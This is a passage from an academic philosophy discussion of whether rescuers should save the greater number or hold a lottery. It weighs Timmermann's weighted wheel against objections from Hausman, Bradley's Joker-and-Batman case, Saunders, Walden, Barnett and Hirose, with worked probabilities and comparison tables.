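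Hausman points out that one could remove such groups before calculating, although he thinks this would not explain why they had made a difference. In the case of the thousand, it would also remove Vong's advantage. The groups to remove are the pairs within each half, since a rescuer who can save two people from the same half can save all 500. Number 300 then has 499 companions in the first half and 500 possible partners in the other. The chance that Vong's lottery saves only a pair becomes 500/999, the same figure Vong objected to in the repeated draw.

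The repeated draw, which Hausman does not discuss, avoids his criticism. At each stage, the rescuer only needs to know who could still join the people already chosen. Anyone who could join them in a smaller group could also join them in a larger group that contains it, so removing the smaller group does not change anyone's chance. In Hausman's example, Diane's chance is 1/3 either way.

He also doubts that any single formula can determine how to weigh equal chances against the number of people who benefit. Suppose a good can go to people 1 to 500, people 501 to 1,000, or people 2 to 999. Tossing a coin between the first two groups gives everyone an equal chance, but the third group is almost twice as large. If the good is a life-saving medicine, Hausman would give it to the 998. If it is a seat at a presidential inauguration, equal chances may matter more. The repeated draw comes close to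 his view about the medicine, since it gives the group of 998 a 99.6 per cent chance. But it would give the same odds for the seats, leaving people 1 and 1,000 with almost no chance of getting a seat.

In Vong's case of the thousand, we need not choose between equal chances and saving more people. Hausman suggests that the most equal treatment may be the one that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible. A coin toss between the two halves gives everyone a 50 per cent chance and always saves 500 people. Each person's chance is about 25 per cent under the repeated draw and about 33 per cent under Vong's lottery, so all 1,000 people would be better off with the coin toss.

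This is a more serious objection to the repeated draw than Vong's, because it does not involve adding up survivors. Like the argument for taking a companion into the boat, it relies on the idea that one should improve people's chances when doing so makes no one worse off. Timmermann could add a rule against using the repeated draw when another procedure would give everyone a better chance. The rescuer would then have to compare whole procedures before starting, instead of settling each conflict between claims as it arises. This rule would change nothing in the case of 500 separate pairs against one group of 500, because any increase in the large group's chance would reduce the chances of people in the pairs.

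## Chances before anyone knows who is on which island

The repeated draw can leave each of a thousand people with a worse chance than a coin toss would. If the rescuer must choose before anyone knows who will be in which group, the individualist lottery can give everyone a worse chance than going straight to the larger group would, even with only three people. Bradley uses such a case to argue for saving the greater number.

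The Joker has taken three hostages, Alice, Bob and Carol. At noon he tells Batman that he will divide them at random into a pair and a single person, and that Batman must tick a box on a form to spare either the larger group or the smaller one. The Joker will kill the others. Batman ticks the larger group. The Joker then divides the hostages, putting Alice and Bob together and leaving Carol alone. At one o'clock he finds he has lost the form and asks Batman to fill in another.

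Bradley argues mainly against the coin toss. At noon, choosing the larger group gives each hostage a 2/3 chance of survival and tossing a coin gives each 1/2, so someone who wants everyone to have the greatest possible equal chance will choose the larger group. At one o'clock the same person has to toss a coin, because Carol would otherwise have no chance. Bradley thinks no plausible principle could require this change. Batman knew at noon that one hostage would end up alone, and he has since learned nothing that should affect his decision.

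### What the wheel costs at noon

It is less clear what the individualist lottery requires at noon. The form doesn't let Batman choose a hostage by name, so Bradley suggests a wheel with two sectors for the larger group and one for the smaller. Alice survives if the wheel picks the larger group and she is in it, or if it picks the smaller group and she is alone. Her chance is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9,

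and Bob and Carol have the same chance. It would not help to let Batman draw a name and save whichever group that hostage joins. Alice would win a third of the time, and when someone else won she would be in the winner's group a third of the time, which again gives 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. Either way, the lottery costs each hostage a one-ninth chance of survival. All three would beg Batman not to spin, and Bradley says that spinning anyway would "fetishize the wheel".

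Perhaps the lottery doesn't apply until the hostages are in their groups. In that case, Batman can tick the larger group at noon, but at one o'clock he has to spin a wheel that gives Carol a 1/3 chance. Adams describes a rescuer who must draw again after finding people who had no ticket, but Batman has known about all three hostages from the start. Bradley adds that Batman might know at noon that the Joker tends to lose forms. Bradley thinks only a crazy person would then plan to fill in the second form differently.

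So the lottery either lowers everyone's chance at noon or makes Batman change course at one o'clock. Bradley concludes that Batman must choose the larger group both times, and that rescuers in general must save the greater number.

### The price of never being discounted

Timmermann anticipated the objection about lower chances. In a passage that Bradley quotes, he admits that people who don't know which island they will be on are less likely to survive under his lottery than under a policy of saving the greater number. But he thinks they would accept a "somewhat lower overall probability" so that no one discounts their claim at the outset. He adds that the gap shrinks as the numbers grow.

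Whether it does depends on which numbers grow. Suppose chance will put one person on one island and the other n − 1 on the other. Saving the greater number gives each person a chance of (n − 1)/n, and the wheel gives each ((n − 1)² + 1)/n². The difference is

(n − 1)/n − ((n − 1)² + 1)/n² = (n − 2)/n².

This gap vanishes as n grows, as Timmermann says, but only because the smaller group never has more than one member. If the larger group contains a share p of all the people, the gap is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which depends only on the proportions. It is 1/9 at two to one, however many people there are, and reaches its maximum of 1/8 at three to one.

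| Sizes of the groups | Each person's chance if the rescuer saves the greater number | Each person's chance with the wheel | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% | 11.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 1 and 99 | 99% | 98.02% | 0.98 |
| 100 and 200 | 66.7% | 55.6% | 11.1 |

Bradley replies that Timmermann gives no argument that it is rational to accept this lower chance of survival. Alice wants a chance at one o'clock only because she wants to survive, and that is a reason to choose the best chance of survival at noon. The loss is tiny when one person is on one island and a great many are on the other, but people who don't care about so small a loss shouldn't care about keeping an even smaller chance in case they end up alone.

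The case of one against 99 shows how small that chance is. Compared with saving the greater number, the wheel saves a given person's life only if that person ends up alone and wins, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The person dies because of the wheel if he or she is among the 99 and the lone person wins, which has a probability of 99 in 10,000.

Timmermann could say that people value having their claims taken seriously for its own sake. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, gives a reason to doubt that self-interest could support this. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people, and will either hold a fair lottery or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. Someone who thinks that either name is equally likely to be there has no self-interested reason to hope for the lottery. Anyone who counts the chance as an extra benefit, on top of the prospect of survival,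 counts the same thing twice. Henning allows that someone might prefer the lottery on moral grounds, but the dispute is about whether there are such grounds. Timmermann's remark faces the same difficulty, because people would accept a lower chance of survival to have their claims taken seriously only if they already believed that it is wrong to discount a claim.

### Has anything changed by one o'clock?

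Timmermann could instead accept that Batman should choose the larger group at noon. He could appeal to a rule against holding a lottery when another procedure gives everyone a better chance, which would also answer Hausman's objection to the repeated draw. By one o'clock this rule no longer excludes the wheel, because ticking the larger group would leave Carol worse off than spinning would. But Timmermann still has to explain why the division of the hostages should matter so much.

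Almeida (2010), in *Chance, Epistemic Probability and Saving Lives*, argues that Bradley overlooks a change in the hostages' chances. He is defending the coin toss, but his argument would equally support the wheel. At noon, ticking the larger group gives each hostage an objective chance of 2/3. At one o'clock, it gives Carol no chance and makes the other two certain to survive. If Batman doesn't know who is alone, each hostage still has a 2/3 probability of survival relative to what Batman knows. Almeida thinks this isn't enough, because Batman does know that ticking the larger group leaves someone with no chance.

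The difficulty with this defence is that it relies on objective chances. As Bradley points out, if everything is determined in advance, the objective chance that someone will be saved is always zero or one. Carol's fate would then be as fixed at noon as an hour later, and the result of spinning a wheel would be fixed too.

*In Defense of Batman* (Lang and Lawlor 2013) offers two replies, also on behalf of the coin toss. One, close to Almeida's, is that equal respect requires different actions before and after the division. The other relies on a prior commitment. Suppose Batman tosses a coin between two hostages, the coin favours Bob, and the Joker loses the form. Batman shouldn't toss again, because that would put Bob back in danger. In the same way, Batman's choice at noon has already spared whoever ends up in the larger group, so he should choose that group again. This doesn't show that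 he should always save the greater number, because a rescuer who first faces the choice at one o'clock has made no such commitment.

Lang and Lawlor then change the story so that the Joker tears up the form and reveals that he had already divided the hostages before noon. They think Batman should now toss a coin, because his choice never took anyone out of danger. On this view, Carol's chance depends on whether the Joker's offer was genuine, which may seem odd, though other commitments also depend on whether an agreement took effect. Supporters of the wheel can also use this reply to explain why Batman should not change course in the original story, provided that the lottery permits his choice at noon.

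This reply also avoids a result that many people would find hard to accept. Bradley imagines that all three hostages have sore throats. One is certain to live, and Batman must choose which of the other two will die. One of his options also cures the survivor's companion of a sore throat. Before the hostages know their positions, each has a slight reason to prefer that option, and Bradley sees no reason for Batman to change his mind once they know. The cure would therefore settle who dies. Kamm, who supports saving the greater number, thinks it would be wrong to deprive someone of a chance of survival for so small a benefit. Bradley accepts the result, but it gives others a reason to doubt that nothing important changes after noon.

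### Chance and the lone fisherman

Saunders thinks it matters how people came to be in their groups. He imagines a ship that breaks up with David and four others on board. Four of the five reach a lifeboat and one is left in the water, and each was equally likely to be that one. Beforehand, all five would have agreed to save the larger group, since that gives each of them an 80 per cent chance of survival, compared with 68 per cent under a weighted lottery. But suppose David is a fisherman who always goes to sea alone, while the other four are on a pleasure trip and only ever sail together. He was never going to be in the larger group, so he has a better reason to object to a rule that always leaves him behind.

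This would preserve a role for Timmermann's wheel, but a smaller one than he gives it, because his islanders get their tickets whatever their history. Saunders also recognises that it would be hard to say which cases involve enough chance. Even David might be in the larger group in a burning building, or when he needs scarce medical treatment, so accepting a general policy of saving the greater number could be in his long-term interest.

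Bradley objects to making the rescuer's duty depend on such histories. Suppose that air and water currents carried each castaway's canoe to one of the islands. Bradley finds it hard to believe that the rescuer must save the larger group if the currents were random, but must toss a coin or spin a wheel if they were not. This is a good objection to relying on objective chance, but it is less effective against Saunders's example. David could predict that he would be alone, whereas people in canoes may have no idea where the currents will take them, even if physical laws determine the result.

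Walden thinks that the rescuer can treat the castaways' positions as the result of a lottery in every standard case, since the rescuer knows only how many people are on each island. If there are three people on one island and two on the other, then from the rescuer's point of view each castaway has a 3/5 chance of being on the fuller island, and therefore of surviving if the boat goes there. Drawing a name gives each a 13/25 chance, and tossing a coin gives each 1/2. Each procedure gives all five castaways the same chance, so Walden considers the three procedures equally fair and uses the number of people saved only to break the tie.

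The ranger may later look through binoculars and see a man in a blue hat on the smaller island. If the boat goes to the larger group, this man has no chance. But Walden argues that the ranger has learned nothing morally important, and that noticing a hat can't make a fair lottery unfair.

Henning's example of the name on the paper counts against Walden's view. Neither person knows whose name is there, but their ignorance doesn't mean anyone has given them a chance. If it did, Henning argues, they could never be wrong in believing that a lottery was fair. The ranger may likewise know nothing about David's habits, but that doesn't give David a chance of being in the larger group. Walden can reply that a ball in a lottery machine may be just as certain to land where it does. But people hold a draw to give everyone an equal chance, and no one arranged David's fishing trips for that purpose.

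### Settled facts or the rescuer's knowledge

Barnett asks supporters of lotteries to say exactly what changes the rescuers' duty. Suppose someone will roll a die at midnight to decide which of six people goes to the small island, and the rescuers must send the ship before they learn the result in the morning. If their duty depends on the settled facts, they must send the ship to the larger group at 11:59 but may have to hold a lottery at 12:01. Barnett finds this odd, since nothing the rescuers could notice has changed.

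Barnett asks how much the rescuers need to know, if their knowledge is what matters. They could call whoever is on the small island "Sam", but that would tell them nothing new. They could learn that this person's surname comes second alphabetically, or even see a photograph, but these details also seem too trivial to change what they ought to do. Barnett's best suggestion is that they need detailed knowledge of what matters in each person's life. But then the case for a lottery would rarely apply to strangers, who are the people the numbers problem is about.

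Timmermann has a particular reason not to rely on the rescuer's knowledge, since his rescuer can draw a name from a hat without knowing which island anyone is on. If this ignorance obliged the rescuer to save the larger group, anyone who knew only people's names and the sizes of the groups would have to give up the lottery.

The view that the settled facts matter would suit his theory better. Once people are on different islands, their claims conflict, whether or not the rescuer knows who is where. But if the six people were also ignorant of the result, they would all still want the ship to go to the larger group at 12:01. Barnett strengthens this point by dividing the decision into six. For each person, the rescuers can choose a 5/6 chance of survival over a 1/6 chance without changing anyone else's chance. Making the better choice all six times amounts to sending the ship to the larger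 group. Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* likewise criticises moral theories that tell us not to do what is best in expectation for everybody.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* offers a possible reply. It argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. When the ship goes to the larger group, each named person has a 5/6 chance, but "whoever is alone" has no chance. The wheel is therefore not worse for everyone under every description. But Timmermann can hardly rely on this, because he puts people's names on the wheel, and all six do worse under those names.

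### Choosing how to fill the lifeboats

In *The New Taurek Problem*, Hirose imagines a rescuer who, unlike those in the cases so far, can control the sizes of the groups. Six sailors are leaving a sinking ship in two lifeboats, each with room for five. The rescuer can reach only one boat before the storm sinks the other, but can tell the sailors by radio how to divide themselves between the boats.

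With a coin toss, the expected number of survivors is three however the six sailors divide between the islands. With the wheel, it is 26/6 if they split five and one, 20/6 if they split four and two, and 18/6 if they split three and three. Hirose argues that Timmermann must be indifferent between these splits, since each sailor has one of the six tickets in every case. If he preferred the five-one split for its higher expected number of survivors, he would be relying on what Hirose calls "probabilistic consequentialism". If he preferred the even split because it is certain to save three people, he would be letting the rescuer's attitude to risk affect the decision.

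But Timmermann can prefer the five-one split without adding up survivors. Suppose the sailors draw lots for their places. Each sailor's chance of survival is then the expected number of survivors divided by six.

| Split | Expected survivors with the wheel | Each sailor's chance with the wheel | Each sailor's chance if the rescuer goes to the fuller boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five and one | 26/6 | 13/18 (72%) | 5/6 (83%) |
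| Four and two | 20/6 | 5/9 (56%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Three and three | 18/6 | 1/2 (50%) | no fuller boat |

Every sailor has a reason to prefer the five-one split for his own sake, so Hirose is wrong that Timmermann must be indifferent. This argument depends on the lots. If the rescuer ordered one particular sailor into the second boat, that sailor's chance of being saved with the wheel would be 1/6, and he would prefer the even split.

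The last column shows the difficulty for Timmermann. If a better chance for every sailor is a reason to split them five and one, it is also a reason to go straight to the fuller boat, which raises each sailor's chance from 72 to 83 per cent. He could reply that the sailor alone in the second boat still has a claim as strong as anyone's. But so does A after losing on Timmermann's wheel, and the rescuer is still allowed to leave A behind. The lone sailor has also lost a draw in which all six had an equal chance, and all six would have asked the rescuer beforehand not to hold another. A fisherman who always sails alone, however, has never been in such a draw.
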